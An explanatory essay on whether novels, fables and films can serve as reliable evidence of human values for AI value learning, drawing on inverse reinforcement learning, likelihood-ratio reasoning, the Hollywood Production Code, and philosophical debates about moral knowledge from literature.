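# Whether Fiction Is Trustworthy Evidence of Human Values for Value Learning

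## Value learning and what a story could be evidence of

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from evidence such as their behaviour, statements or writing, instead of giving it a list of values. Fiction is one possible source of evidence, since there is a great deal of it and most of it concerns people who want things, make choices and live with the results. A work of fiction is a story whose maker invents some or all of the people and events, and invites an audience to imagine them without claiming that they happened. Whether an AI system could rely on what it learns from fiction is a question for statistics, philosophy and psychology as much as for computer science. It is difficult partly because "values" can mean several different things.

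Researchers study value learning because nobody knows how to write human values down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015) imagines a very capable system told only to cure cancer. Nothing in that instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. A programmer can forbid both, but the system may then turn to a similar harmful method that the programmer overlooked. Soares compares the problem to recognising a cat in a video. A formal rule for what a cat looks like is close to impossible to write, but engineers can train a program on examples. Value learning takes the same approach to human goals. Learning those goals is not enough, however, because a system that understands what people want may still have no motive to act on it.

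Much of the technical literature uses "value" to mean preference, or what a person would choose or wants to be the case. Stuart Russell (2017), a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, defined values in his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* as "whatever it is that the human would prefer their life to be like". A norm, by contrast, is a community's shared expectation about how people should behave. A dinner guest may prefer to go home at nine but stay until eleven because leaving early is rude. Someone who saw only that the guest left at eleven would learn about the norm and could easily mistake it for the guest's preference.

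### Working backwards from behaviour

The best-known technique for value learning is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule for scoring what happens, and the program finds behaviour that scores well by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In an essay for Edge, a website for writing by scientists, Russell gives the example of a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. Grinding beans and boiling water would make very little sense unless the owner wanted coffee, so the robot raises its estimate of how much coffee matters to this person at that hour. The robot learns what would help its owner without coming to want coffee itself.

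*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this ambiguity mathematically and notes that several reward functions typically fit the same behaviour. It adds that the true link between human preferences and behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture in full.

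Mistakes make it even harder to infer what people value from what they do. Russell points out in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that when two people play chess, one of them usually loses, but not on purpose. An observer who knew nothing about chess players could read the loser's moves as a poor attempt to win or as an excellent attempt to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that behaviour does not divide uniquely into a goal and a way of pursuing it. Favouring simple explanations does not solve this, because some of the simple explanations are badly wrong. The observer has to assume something about what counts as an error, and observing more behaviour, even in new situations, cannot supply that assumption.

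People also have values they never get to show. De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to run away from one. Such gaps hardly matter for a program that picks songs, but they matter a great deal for a system able to bring about unprecedented events, since no one has ever displayed an attitude to those. De Font-Reaulx proposes to fill the gaps by inferring values from other values. For example, a person who cares about bodily safety will not want the scorpion. To make such inferences, a machine needs information about why people want things as well as what they want, and a record of someone getting a flu shot doesn't include the reason.

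*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a 2022 analysis of the same ambiguity, studies many data sources partly because they may complement each other and so remove some of the ambiguity. Stories look like a promising complement because a novelist can put a character in a situation that few people ever meet and state the character's reasons outright.

### Russell's suggestion about novels

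In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Russell said that people learn about other people by reading novels and seeing what the characters choose. Sometimes the author explains a character's motive, and sometimes the reader has to infer it. He suggested that machines could use this wealth of material to build "a general prior about human preferences".

In statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before looking at a particular case. A machine with a prior from novels would start by assuming that a stranger probably loves her children and dislikes humiliation, then revise that assumption as it learned more about her. In Russell's example, the machine learns that a person is a vegan, then that the same person voted for Donald Trump, tries to reconcile the two facts, and gradually builds a model of that individual.

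The second step protects against some errors in the first better than others. If novels gave the machine a wrong idea about breakfast, a week in the house would correct it, but a wrong idea about how people feel towards some unprecedented catastrophe could last indefinitely, because the individual never does anything that would expose it. The prior therefore has the most influence in the scorpion cases, which are also the cases that made stories attractive as evidence.

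At the TED conference, Russell called books "very biased in the evidence they contain", with their kings, princes and elite white men. He expected that designers would build the machine to interpret them correctly, but did not explain how. Another of his examples, from the podcast, shows what correct interpretation would involve. When we see someone press buttons at a cash machine and take the money, we perceive at once that she is withdrawing cash. If she steps back and does it all again, we are puzzled until we notice the camera and realise that she is acting in a film, so the same movements have a different purpose. Actions in a novel are like hers, because the author chose all of them with an audience in mind. Some critics go further and object that invented events can be no evidence at all.

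### Five things to infer from one text

Russell wants to learn preferences. Others have gone to the same shelf for something different. *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016) describes the heroes of entertaining fiction as enacting the values of the culture they belong to, in matters from eating at a restaurant to saving the world, and treats their actions as demonstrations of socially appropriate behaviour. That is a claim about norms. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) likewise takes norms from stories as a prior for an artificial agent. A story that is good evidence for one of these purposes may be bad evidence for the other, and at least five targets need separating:

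- how people behave, meaning what they in fact do and how often;
- what a community expects, meaning its norms;
- what the author values;
- what the audience values;
- what is morally right, whatever any of these people think.

In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, attributed to Aesop, a hungry grasshopper asks the ants for some of their grain in winter. The ants ask what it did all summer, and it replies that it sang. They give it nothing and tell it to dance now.

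The tale is close to worthless as evidence of behaviour. It cannot show how often people with full barns turn away a hungry neighbour, because the plot requires a refusal whether refusals are common or rare. It is much better evidence of a norm. The joke only works on listeners who already think that one ought to provide for the winter while the weather is good, so its circulation suggests that they did think so. But it supports "lay in stores" far better than "refuse the idle", since a community can consider both thrift and charity duties and tell a different story about each.

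We can learn very little about the author from the fable, since it passed through many tellers and Aesop himself may be a legend. Even when the author is known, his values can be unclear. Jean de La Fontaine published a famous French version in 1668 but left out the moral, and readers still argue about whose side he took. The fable is somewhat better evidence about its audience. People have repeated it for some two thousand years, so they must have found something in it, but that could be the lesson about thrift, the neatness of the ants' reply, or sympathy for the singer. The ants' refusal is one answer to whether one may let an idle neighbour starve, but it gives no reason to believe that answer.

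The gap between norms and morality widens with the age of the book. Russell told 80,000 Hours about the old adventure stories he read with his children. In the eighteenth-century ones, men who land on an unexplored island shoot the first animal they see. In the nineteenth-century ones they sometimes do, and by the twentieth century no one would think of doing that first. This sequence is informative about what writers and readers took for granted. But a machine that averaged all the books would get an attitude to animals that may fit no period, and the average would not show which period was right.

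Russell would not include moral truth among the things a machine should learn. He does not believe in an objective moral truth, and argues that even if one existed, a machine pursuing it would be dangerous, because human benefit might count for little in that truth. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, replied that if such a truth exists, it is by definition what one ought to follow. The dispute matters for fiction because some people value literature for seeming to show what is wrong with the norms of its day. To say those norms are wrong is to make a moral claim, which evidence about preferences or customs does not establish, however good that evidence is.

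### Events, verdicts and reactions

Russell said in his talk that most writing is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". He counts the upset as data too, and in the Edge essay he calls the evidence about attitudes to actions crucial. It lets a machine learn from bad behaviour without copying it. A newspaper report of a theft describes a theft and public anger that both took place, whereas a novelist invents both. A program that recorded a character's outrage as a human reaction would be treating what the author imagined as evidence of how people actually responded.

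When using fiction as evidence of human values, it is better to separate the story's events, the narrator's verdicts and the readers' reactions. The events include everything the characters do, think and feel. The verdicts are judgments made in the telling, such as an approving adjective, an aside, or the moral that editors often printed beneath a fable. The reactions come from real people, such as a child who hears the fable of the ants and the grasshopper and asks why the ants didn't share.

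A narrator's verdicts can be the opposite of the author's. In Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), the narrator calmly recommends that the Irish poor sell their infants as food. Swift was attacking people who treated the poor as livestock. A program that took the narrator's verdicts for the author's would learn the opposite of what Swift believed, and it would make the same mistake, usually in less extreme form, with other unreliable narrators.

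Readers' reactions, by contrast, are the behaviour of real people, so they bear directly on what an audience values. But readers are judging a case that the author arranged, using the facts that the author chose to reveal. A machine that reads only novels also gets events and verdicts without readers' reactions, which are found in reviews, letters, classroom essays and online arguments.

### Why language models make the question practical

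In 2017, Russell was describing a future possibility, and he said that machines could not yet read with understanding. Developers now train language models on very large collections of books and web text, which include fiction, reviews of it and arguments about it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and after each attempt an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. A model that predicts well can continue a sermon or a murderer's confession. In post-training, the developer shapes the pretrained model into an assistant, for instance by having people compare pairs of answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer.

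The dispute over the word "value" returns at that comparison stage. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises developers for substituting preferences for values in post-training, a choice it traces to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices reveal what they value. Pretraining on fiction involves no comparable decision, because the objective is only to predict the text. It does not specify whether a given novel should count as evidence of people's conduct, their customs, its author's convictions, or none of these.

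The two stages loosely resemble Russell's plan, with a broad start from books and refinement afterwards, but the differences are large. Predicting what comes next in a novel is a different task from estimating what people want, and post-training often fits a model to the pooled judgments of many raters, whereas Russell had a single person in mind.

Soares retells an old parable about a program that seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny one, so the program had only learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. A learner could make a similar mistake with stories. If the murderer gets caught in most of the crime novels it reads, it could conclude that murderers usually get caught, that people think they should be, or that readers enjoy seeing it happen. Each conclusion would predict the next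 crime novel about equally well. To trust fiction as evidence, we would need to know how strongly a given story favours one of these conclusions over the others.

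## A statistical account of stories as evidence

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another when it is more probable under the first. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of one means the evidence does not help us choose between them. Whether stories ever help is open to doubt, and the best-known doubter is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality.

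### The fallacy of fictional evidence

Yudkowsky coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a talk in 2003, according to LessWrong, the forum he later founded. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the website Read the Sequences, begins by describing how people kept answering with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when he brought up advanced AI. They treated the films more like historical precedents than prophecies, as if the war with the machines had taken place on another planet.

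One of his objections is that storytellers and forecasters have different jobs. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. That may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it would be no fun to watch.

A careful viewer could try to correct for this bias, but Yudkowsky thinks correction is not enough, because stories carry no probabilities. In his parody of a probabilistic story, an explorer creeps into an alien ship holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A real novelist has to pick one weapon, and such choices produce a very specific scenario. Anyone who starts by asking whether that scenario will come true has skipped most of the work of narrowing down the possibilities.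 Yudkowsky measures that work in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. If it takes 100 bits to single out something like *The Matrix*, the person asking about it has assumed about 98 of them.

Yudkowsky also caught himself committing the fallacy. In a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has advanced technology but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Tunç was not real. The example was evidence only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might have nothing to do with what Vinge expected of the future.

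Learning about a story's author helps little with forecasting. Vinge had no advanced implants to examine, so his opinion of them was worth little more than anyone else's. But he and the people who bought his books did have values, so learning about him helps with value learning. The same distinction applies to Bostrom's missing film. Its absence has no bearing on how likely extinction is, but it is decent evidence that audiences like a struggle with someone to cheer for.

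The lack of probabilities does some damage in both cases. Nobody needs a probability distribution to convey that it is bad to betray a friend. A learner does need to know how bad it is compared with other things, and how many people think so, and a novel offers one betrayal with one set of consequences. Yudkowsky's complaint that films decide which questions people ask applies to values in full. A learner brought up on novels would know a great deal about adultery and revenge and very little about pensions, though people care about all three. And for anyone who wants to know how often liars get caught in real life, which is a question about events, the whole objection stands. (Philosophers who use a story as a thought experiment are not relying on its events in this way, since they only ask readers to judge the case.)

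### From the character's choice to the author's

To learn values from choices, a program needs some model of how the two are connected. The usual model assumes that people choose noisily: they tend to pick what they like best, but not every time. The probability of an action rises with exp(β × reward), where "exp" is the exponential function, the reward is how much the person values the result, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Dividing by the total over all the available options turns this into a probability:

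P(action) = exp(β × reward of that action) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over every option

Suppose that returning a lost wallet is worth 1 to someone and keeping it is worth 0. If β is 2, she returns it about 88% of the time. If β is 0, she returns it half the time. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use this model, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. It is one of two models that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) adopts.

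The model goes wrong when the person choosing is a fictional character. In the third act of *Hamlet*, the prince finds his uncle Claudius, who murdered his father, alone and at prayer. He draws his sword, thinks about it and walks away. A program that treated this as noisy choice would infer that Hamlet does not much want revenge, or that he has a low β. It would not account for the fact that killing Claudius then would end the play more than two acts early. Hamlet had no options to sum over, because Shakespeare made the choice for him. Shakespeare's options included having Claudius leave the room a minute sooner.

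We can keep the formula if we treat the author as the one choosing. Jeon and colleagues give a general recipe: specify the options the person had, then translate each option into the outcomes the person cares about. When someone switches off a robot, for example, the options are to press the button or leave it alone, and pressing it translates into the robot standing still from then on. An author's options are the stories she could have written. Each story's score depends on how well it suits her own values, how she expects her audience to take it, and how well it fits the genre. The probability that she writes a given story rises with exp(β × score). Censorship instead removes stories from her options before she chooses.

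The learner sees only the story, and several combinations of motives could have produced it. A novelist might punish a liar because she hates lying or because she thinks her readers do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews proofs that choices alone do not determine a unique combination of what a person wants, what they believe, and how heavily they discount the future. The usual remedy is to know one of these already. If we know that a player wants only to win, for example, her choices when serving can reveal her beliefs. By the same reasoning, a hack who writes purely for money may be better evidence of the public's values than a great novelist, because we know what he wants and can infer what he thinks will sell.

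Even writers who care only about sales have to learn what readers will buy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still learning, and prove that if we know only that a person's choices approach the best ones on average, we can identify the best choice but not, in general, how much better it is than the others. A writer who gradually settles on endings in which the liar suffers may have discovered what readers like most, but we would still not know whether readers would have minded an ending in which the liar does not suffer.

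Jeon and colleagues also warn that if the learner has to guess what the options were, it may guess wrong and infer the wrong values. Readers of fiction nearly always have to guess, because they see the published ending and seldom learn which endings an editor or a censor rejected.

### How much one story is worth

Suppose a learner wants to know whether a community condemns lying or is indifferent to it, and reads a story in which a liar comes to a bad end. Suppose also that authors write that ending with probability 0.8 if the community condemns lying and 0.5 if it is indifferent, since even indifferent people may enjoy seeing a trickster caught. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. If the learner first thought the two possibilities equally likely, the odds that the community condemns lying are now 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 62%.

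| What the learner reads | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the community condemns lying |
|---|---|---|
| One story, liar punished | 1.6 | 62% |
| One story, liar escapes | 0.4 | 29% |
| Ten independent stories, liar punished in all | about 110 | 99% |
| Ten copies of one convention | 1.6 | 62% |
| Any number from a genre that punishes liars 95% of the time either way | 1 | 50% |

The ratios of independent stories multiply, so ten stories in which the liar is punished give a combined ratio of about 110 to 1, even though each story is weak evidence. However, ten punishments in ten stories would be unusual. In a community that condemns lying, we should expect about two liars in ten to escape, and eight punishments with two escapes give a ratio of only about 7 to 1.

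Independent stories are also rare. If nine authors copied their ending from a tenth, their stories would have ended the same way whatever the community thought, so they add no evidence. A learner that treated all ten stories as independent would be 99% sure when the evidence justifies only 62%. Real copies provide a little more evidence than this, because authors choose what to copy and readers choose what to keep buying. In the last row, the genre requires the ending, so even the original provides no evidence, and reading more of these stories would not change the learner's estimate.

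### Hollywood under the Production Code

American cinema came close to the last row for about two decades. In March 1930 the studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, adopted *The Motion Picture Production Code*, often called the Hays Code. It forbade films from throwing the audience's sympathy "to the side of crime, wrongdoing, evil or sin". Studios often ignored the Code until 1934, when the association set up an office to approve films before release.

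In later printings, the association's pamphlet, *A Code to Govern the Making of Motion and Talking Pictures* (1934), allowed a kidnapping story only if the kidnapping was not the main theme, the victim was not a child, the film left out the details of the crime, and the kidnappers made no profit and were punished. Films could not show a criminal killing a policeman. According to a foreword from December 1944, the office had by then worked on more than six thousand features.

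Before strict enforcement, endings varied. Edgar Dale, a researcher at Ohio State University, studied what happened to 57 criminals in forty films. Arthur Kellogg's *Minds Made by the Movies* reports that fifteen of their 62 crimes went wholly unpunished. John Grierson's *Children and the Cinema* gives the figure as fifteen criminals rather than fifteen crimes, but the share is about a quarter either way. When a villain could still escape, his capture could be evidence about the audience. Once the office prohibited escapes, a kidnapper would be punished whether Americans hated kidnappers or admired them. A learner that gave each of ten such films a likelihood ratio of 1.6 would be 99% sure that Americans condemned kidnapping, which was true but not something the films could show.

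The men who drafted Hollywood's Production Code thought that films "reproduce the morality of the men who use the pictures", but their rules made this less true. In Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca* (1938), Maxim de Winter kills his first wife and gets away with it. In Alfred Hitchcock's 1940 film she dies in an accident, because under the Code a murderer could not go free. The film's ending therefore doesn't show how Hitchcock or his audience felt about Maxim. The novel's ending is better evidence of how du Maurier felt about him, because she could have had him hanged and chose not to.

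Jia and Strömberg (2025), in *Moral Regulation and Cultural Production*, compared American films with foreign ones and found that the American films' compliance with the Production Code's moral rules rose sharply after 1935 and stayed high for two decades. Filmmakers complied more within each genre and also made fewer dramas and more westerns and action films. Protagonists became less likely to be women or working class, though the Code did not require this. A learner that knew about the Code and disregarded the punishment of criminals in these films could still draw the wrong conclusions from who was on screen. It also would not know exactly when to start discounting. The film historian Richard Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, rejects a clear division between films made before and after 1934 and describes the Code as a system of conventions that developed gradually.

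The reasons printed with the Code may be better evidence of what audiences valued than the films are. The drafters distinguished sins that repel audiences, such as lying, murder and cruelty, from sins that attract them, such as banditry, daring thefts and revenge. They thought the repellent sins needed less care because audiences condemn them by instinct, but the attractive ones needed great care. The rules were therefore strictest where the drafters expected the audience to side with the sinner, so a bandit may die at the end of a 1930s film because audiences liked bandits.

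### Whether stated motives help

Real behaviour is also imperfect evidence of values, even though no author is involved. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make. They describe a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes every bias and weakness. Any pair that produces the observed behaviour fits the evidence perfectly.

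If a real prince spares his uncle, we might say that he wants revenge but lost his nerve. His behaviour would also fit other explanations. He could be a flawless planner who, at every moment of his life, wanted to do exactly what he did. He could want nothing and act out of habit. Or he could want the reverse of everything we suppose and be perfectly bad at getting it. Favouring the simplest explanation does not help, because the flawless planner and the creature of habit are probably simpler to describe than a man with ordinary human biases. The reversed prince is about as simple as the one we believe in, because their descriptions differ only by two minus signs, one on what he wants and one on how he pursues it.

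Characters in fiction explain themselves, but their explanations do not supply what is missing. Hamlet says that if he kills Claudius at prayer, Claudius will go to heaven, so he would rather wait and catch him in some sin that will damn him. Samuel Johnson took him at his word and found the speech too horrible to read out. Hazlitt and Coleridge thought he was making an excuse for delay. All three had Hamlet's stated motive, yet they disagreed about which part was desire and which was weakness. Speech is a kind of behaviour, so the proof covers it as well, and the reversed prince also misreports what he wants.

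A narrator can settle questions about a character's mind that Hamlet cannot. In *Middlemarch*, George Eliot's narrator makes it plain that Dorothea is mistaken about the man she marries, and because Eliot invented Dorothea, there is no further fact for a reader to check. Unlike records of real conduct, novels therefore contain actions labelled with the desire behind them and the error that spoiled them. But the labels in *Middlemarch* reflect Eliot's own theory of how people go wrong.

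That theory could be useful to a learner. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how people often agree about one another's motives, given that the proof applies to people too. They answer that people share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Novelists rely on these assumptions. A learner might do better to use novels to learn how people tell a desire from a mistake, and then apply that to the behaviour of real people, than to learn the desires themselves from novels. The choice of novelists would matter, since Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways in research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. The learner's designers would also have to decide that narrators deserve trust, which is another normative assumption.

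### Showing and doing

A story can also be more informative than real life if one of its author's purposes is to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares cooking a chicken for dinner with showing a novice how to cook one. The teacher makes sure the novice sees her wash her hands after touching the raw meat.

Their model builds on noisy choice, starting with the probability that someone simply doing a task would take each course of action. A teacher anticipates what an observer will infer from each action and favours those that point to the right reward. For example, someone teaching the idea of even numbers does better with 2, 18 and 202 than with 2, 2 and 2, although a random draw would produce either set equally often.

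Ho and colleagues tested the model on people moving through grids on a screen. In one experiment, where the grid had three possible goals, participants who had to show a partner where the reward was took the more revealing route 1.82 times out of three on average, against 1.05 for participants who were only collecting it. In another experiment, some tile colours were safe and others carried a points penalty. Participants demonstrating for a partner, who would have to apply the lesson to a new grid, took detours to walk on the safe colours and doubled back over them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for participants who were just doing the task.

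Ho and colleagues gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumed that people were simply doing the task. The program recovered the rewards better from showing than from doing, even though a learner with that assumption might conclude that the demonstrators enjoyed pacing up and down. In principle, a demonstration should be most informative to a learner that treats it as one, but the researchers left it to later work to test whether such a learner would gain even more.

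Many fables are demonstrations of this kind. In Aesop's story of the boy who cried wolf, the boy raises false alarms until the villagers stop believing him, and when a real wolf arrives nobody comes. One lie with a mild penalty would be more lifelike but would teach less. In the invented example, suppose that tellers who meant to condemn lying punished the liar 95% of the time instead of 80%, while indifferent tellers stayed at 50%. The ratio would rise from 1.6 to 1.9. This helps only with learning about norms. Making the lesson clearer makes the fable worse evidence of how often liars suffer for lying, just as the cook's careful washing exaggerates what people do in their own kitchens.

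With stories, the learner does need to know that it is watching a lesson, and what kind of lesson. The people in the experiments taught by doing the right thing, but storytellers often teach by having a character do the wrong thing. A program that treated the boy who cried wolf as a model would learn to raise false alarms. The demonstrators also had a reason to be accurate, because their bonus depended on how well their partner did. The Production Code was also meant to teach, but its purpose was to make audiences respect the law, whether or not they already did. A learner that recognises a lesson knows what the teacher wants people to believe, but would need other evidence to find out whether people believe it.

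## Philosophical arguments about moral knowledge from literature

A lesson can be false even when a storyteller teaches it clearly and a whole community accepts it. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether literature helps readers learn what is true, especially about how to live. Literary cognitivism is the view that it does, and that this is part of its value as literature.

Plato thought poets pretended to knowledge they lacked. In the *Republic*, Socrates asks which city Homer helped to govern better and which war anyone won on his advice. He argues that Homer described generals and statesmen without knowing how to do their work, and that he stirred up feelings a sensible person tries to control. Aristotle replied in the *Poetics* that poetry is more philosophical than history, because a historian tells us what Alcibiades did, while a poet tells us what a certain kind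 of person would probably do. The poet may invent events as long as the characters act as such people probably would. This leaves open Plato's question of how poets know what such people would do, which modern sceptics still raise.

### Nussbaum on learning to see

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum is the best-known modern cognitivist. In *Love's Knowledge*, Nussbaum (1990) argues that ethical understanding requires emotion as well as intellect, and that seeing particular people and situations accurately has a certain priority. Many of her examples come from Henry James, whose late novels follow characters at length as they try to work out what is going on around them.

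In *The Golden Bowl* (1904), Maggie Verver, a rich young American, marries an Italian prince, and her widowed father, Adam, marries her friend Charlotte. Maggie then discovers that the prince and Charlotte are lovers. To save her marriage she has to part from her father, and he has to let her go. In a scene that Nussbaum singles out, Adam finally does so when he pictures Maggie as a sea creature, floating in a warm sea and in no danger of sinking except in play. Nussbaum counts the picture as a moral achievement apart from anything it leads him to do. Through it he sees his daughter as a free and sexually mature woman, and it sets the tone of what he says afterwards. The rule that parents should respect their grown children's independence would have given him an aim, but not a way to part from Maggie without hurting her.

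Nussbaum (2003) argues in *Literature and Ethical Theory* that reading novels can give people practice in ethical deliberation. A novel by James "does not simply represent ethical deliberation, it incites it", because readers have to decide for themselves what matters in a scene. They also practise with nothing at stake, whereas self-interest distorts what they see in their own lives. She makes this claim only for the novels she loves and others like them.

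### The skier in the cartoon

The philosopher Gregory Currie doubts that James knew enough to train anyone. Currie's essay *Cracks in the glass* begins with a novice who wants to ski like a champion. Champions move too fast for the novice to follow, so a slow-motion film would help. An instructor without a film might draw a cartoon instead. He can make it as slow and detailed as he likes, but it contains only what he believes about skiing. If he is wrong about how to lean into a turn, the skier in the cartoon will still look superb, and the novice will learn the instructor's mistake.

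Currie thinks that novelists show us the moral mind in slow motion on the same terms. In James's scene, Adam pictures his daughter as a sea creature, and the image leads him to do the right thing. Currie sees little reason to believe that this is a good way of meeting your obligations to your daughter. But James wrote the scene beautifully, and a reader who finds the image moving may feel that she has learned how moral insight works, when she has learned only how James imagined it. Currie calls this an illusion of insight. Critics do not correct it, because they are experts on literature and seldom ask whether a novelist's psychology is sound.

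For comparison, he cites experiments in which people became more willing to help after seeing the names of good friends too briefly to notice them. Other laboratories have since failed to replicate many findings of that kind. This weakens the comparison but supports the complaint behind it, because psychologists could find out that they were wrong about the names, while nobody has a comparable way to find out whether James was wrong about Adam.

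Nobody requires novelists to be accurate. Jones (2019), in *The Paradox of Fact from Fiction*, points out that Conan Doyle could write a Sherlock Holmes story about a snake that obeys a whistle without finding out whether snakes can do that, which they can't. Jones had used William Kennedy's novels about Albany, New York, as a guide to the city. When he asked Kennedy at a book signing what a novelist may alter, Kennedy answered, "In fiction, you can change anything."

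The best reply is that readers check fiction against their own experience, judging whether a character's behaviour is plausible by comparing it with people they have known. Jones accepts that this can justify a belief, but it works best on subjects the reader already knows well, where a novel has least to add. Genre also provides a partial check. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) discusses Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies*, a novel about the fall of Anne Boleyn. A reader can reasonably conclude from it that Boleyn was tried for treason, because historical novelists normally keep to the major events. It would be much less reasonable to conclude that she was as malign as Mantel makes her, because the records are unclear about her motives and Mantel claims the right to speculate about them.

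Currie also argues that readers are off their guard. He describes an experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people an account of a crime with some false statements clearly marked in red. Some participants had to search for digits while they read. When the false statements made the crime sound worse, these distracted readers recommended longer sentences than people who never saw the statements. Currie suspects that difficult literary prose distracts readers in the same way, so the greatest novels might spread error most effectively. That step looks weak, because Currie and colleagues cite later research in which the difficulty of the style made no significant difference to what readers believed.

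Even if Currie is right about James, his objection concerns the fine detail of moral thought and leaves much of ordinary psychology unaffected. He doesn't dispute that we can see why a man is walking away from a car with a petrol can, or that a child is unhappy. Russell's plan to give machines a prior from novels mostly needs this ordinary psychology, but a machine could learn that from almost any kind of writing. Novels are special for the fine detail, which is where Currie's objection is strongest.

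### Whether reading improves anyone

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, attacks Nussbaum on different grounds in *Against Ethical Criticism* (Posner, 1997), denying that immersion in literature makes people better. He argues that Germany was often described as the most cultured nation in the world, yet its culture did not protect it from Hitler. He also cites Oliver Wendell Holmes, who was probably the best-read judge ever to sit on the Supreme Court and who wrote the opinion upholding compulsory sterilisation. Professors of literature, he adds, do not seem to behave better than other people. Posner grants that novels can help us understand people unlike ourselves, but he argues that this need not make us better, since demagogues also understand people very well.

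These anecdotes have no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same Germans would have behaved if they had read less. Nussbaum also never claimed that every classic improves every reader. But she did claim an effect, and she offers no measurements of it.

Posner's stronger objection is about which novels Nussbaum chooses. *Poetic Justice* discusses Dickens's *Hard Times*, which mocks a crude kind of economic thinking; E. M. Forster's *Maurice*, about a gay man in Edwardian England; and Richard Wright's *Native Son*, about a poor black man in Chicago. Posner observes that all three match positions she already held. In his view, someone who treated novels as a source of moral insight would also read novels that take the opposite side, and would risk changing her mind. He thinks she can find guidance in *The Golden Bowl* only by ignoring other readings. A reader can sympathise with Charlotte,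 who loses the prince because she is poor, and find Maggie an insufferable rich girl throughout.

Nussbaum's allies disagree about which novels to choose. Maitzen (2006), a literary scholar, accepts her theory of how novels contribute to ethics but finds the Jamesian way of seeing elitist and "morally inert", and recommends *Middlemarch* instead. Because two critics can share the theory and still disagree about whether James trains or dulls moral perception, the theory alone is not enough to identify which novels to trust.

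Nussbaum concedes in reply that fiction can corrupt. For every reader who learns from Faulkner or Dickens to respect people with mental disabilities, she says, dozens will absorb crude stereotypes of them from other fiction. She therefore thinks readers need moral theory to help them choose books and criticise the books they love. They should test their convictions and theories against each other and adjust both until they fit. A novel can change the outcome by making some conviction more vivid or more precise. But on this account a novel is never independent evidence of what is right, because the reader needs some idea of what is right before she can decide whether to trust it.

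### Truisms, and truth as beside the point

Jerome Stolnitz, an American philosopher of art, argued in 1992 that the truths people extract from literature are trivial. In his view, *Pride and Prejudice* without its characters leaves only the truth that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart. Ian McEwan's novel *Saturday* contains a similar example, in which a neurosurgeon reads *Anna Karenina* and *Madame Bovary* at his daughter's urging and concludes that adultery is "understandable but wrong".

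Noël Carroll, another American philosopher of art, answers that literature mostly teaches us how to apply what we already believe. Everyone agrees that we shouldn't help our friends do evil, but a person can know that loyalty has limits and still fail to notice when she has reached one. In the film *The Third Man*, a writer learns that his oldest friend has been selling diluted penicillin, and he has to decide whether to betray him to the police. Currie and colleagues use the film to illustrate the problem of platitudes, but they also suggest that a vivid reminder of a platitude can help people act on it.

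Critics who call the moral lessons of literature trivial are thinking of educated adults, who already know them. A machine that did not know that adultery hurts people would learn something important from *Anna Karenina*.

Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen made a different objection in 1994. As Currie and colleagues summarise them, they allow that people may learn from fiction but deny that this is what makes it valuable as art. Harold, in an overview of the debate, describes a stronger version, on which readers who treat a novel as a source of learning are no longer treating it as literature. Either claim would refute literary cognitivism as philosophers usually define it, but people could still use novels as evidence, because that doesn't require appreciating them as literature. The objection matters indirectly, because people who value novels for something other than truth have no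 strong reason to weed out the false ones. Readers forgive great books for views they find monstrous. Posner compares a novel's moral content to the clay a sculptor shapes, and he thinks that *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which has the right view of slavery, has not survived as literature.

### Judging a case that never happened

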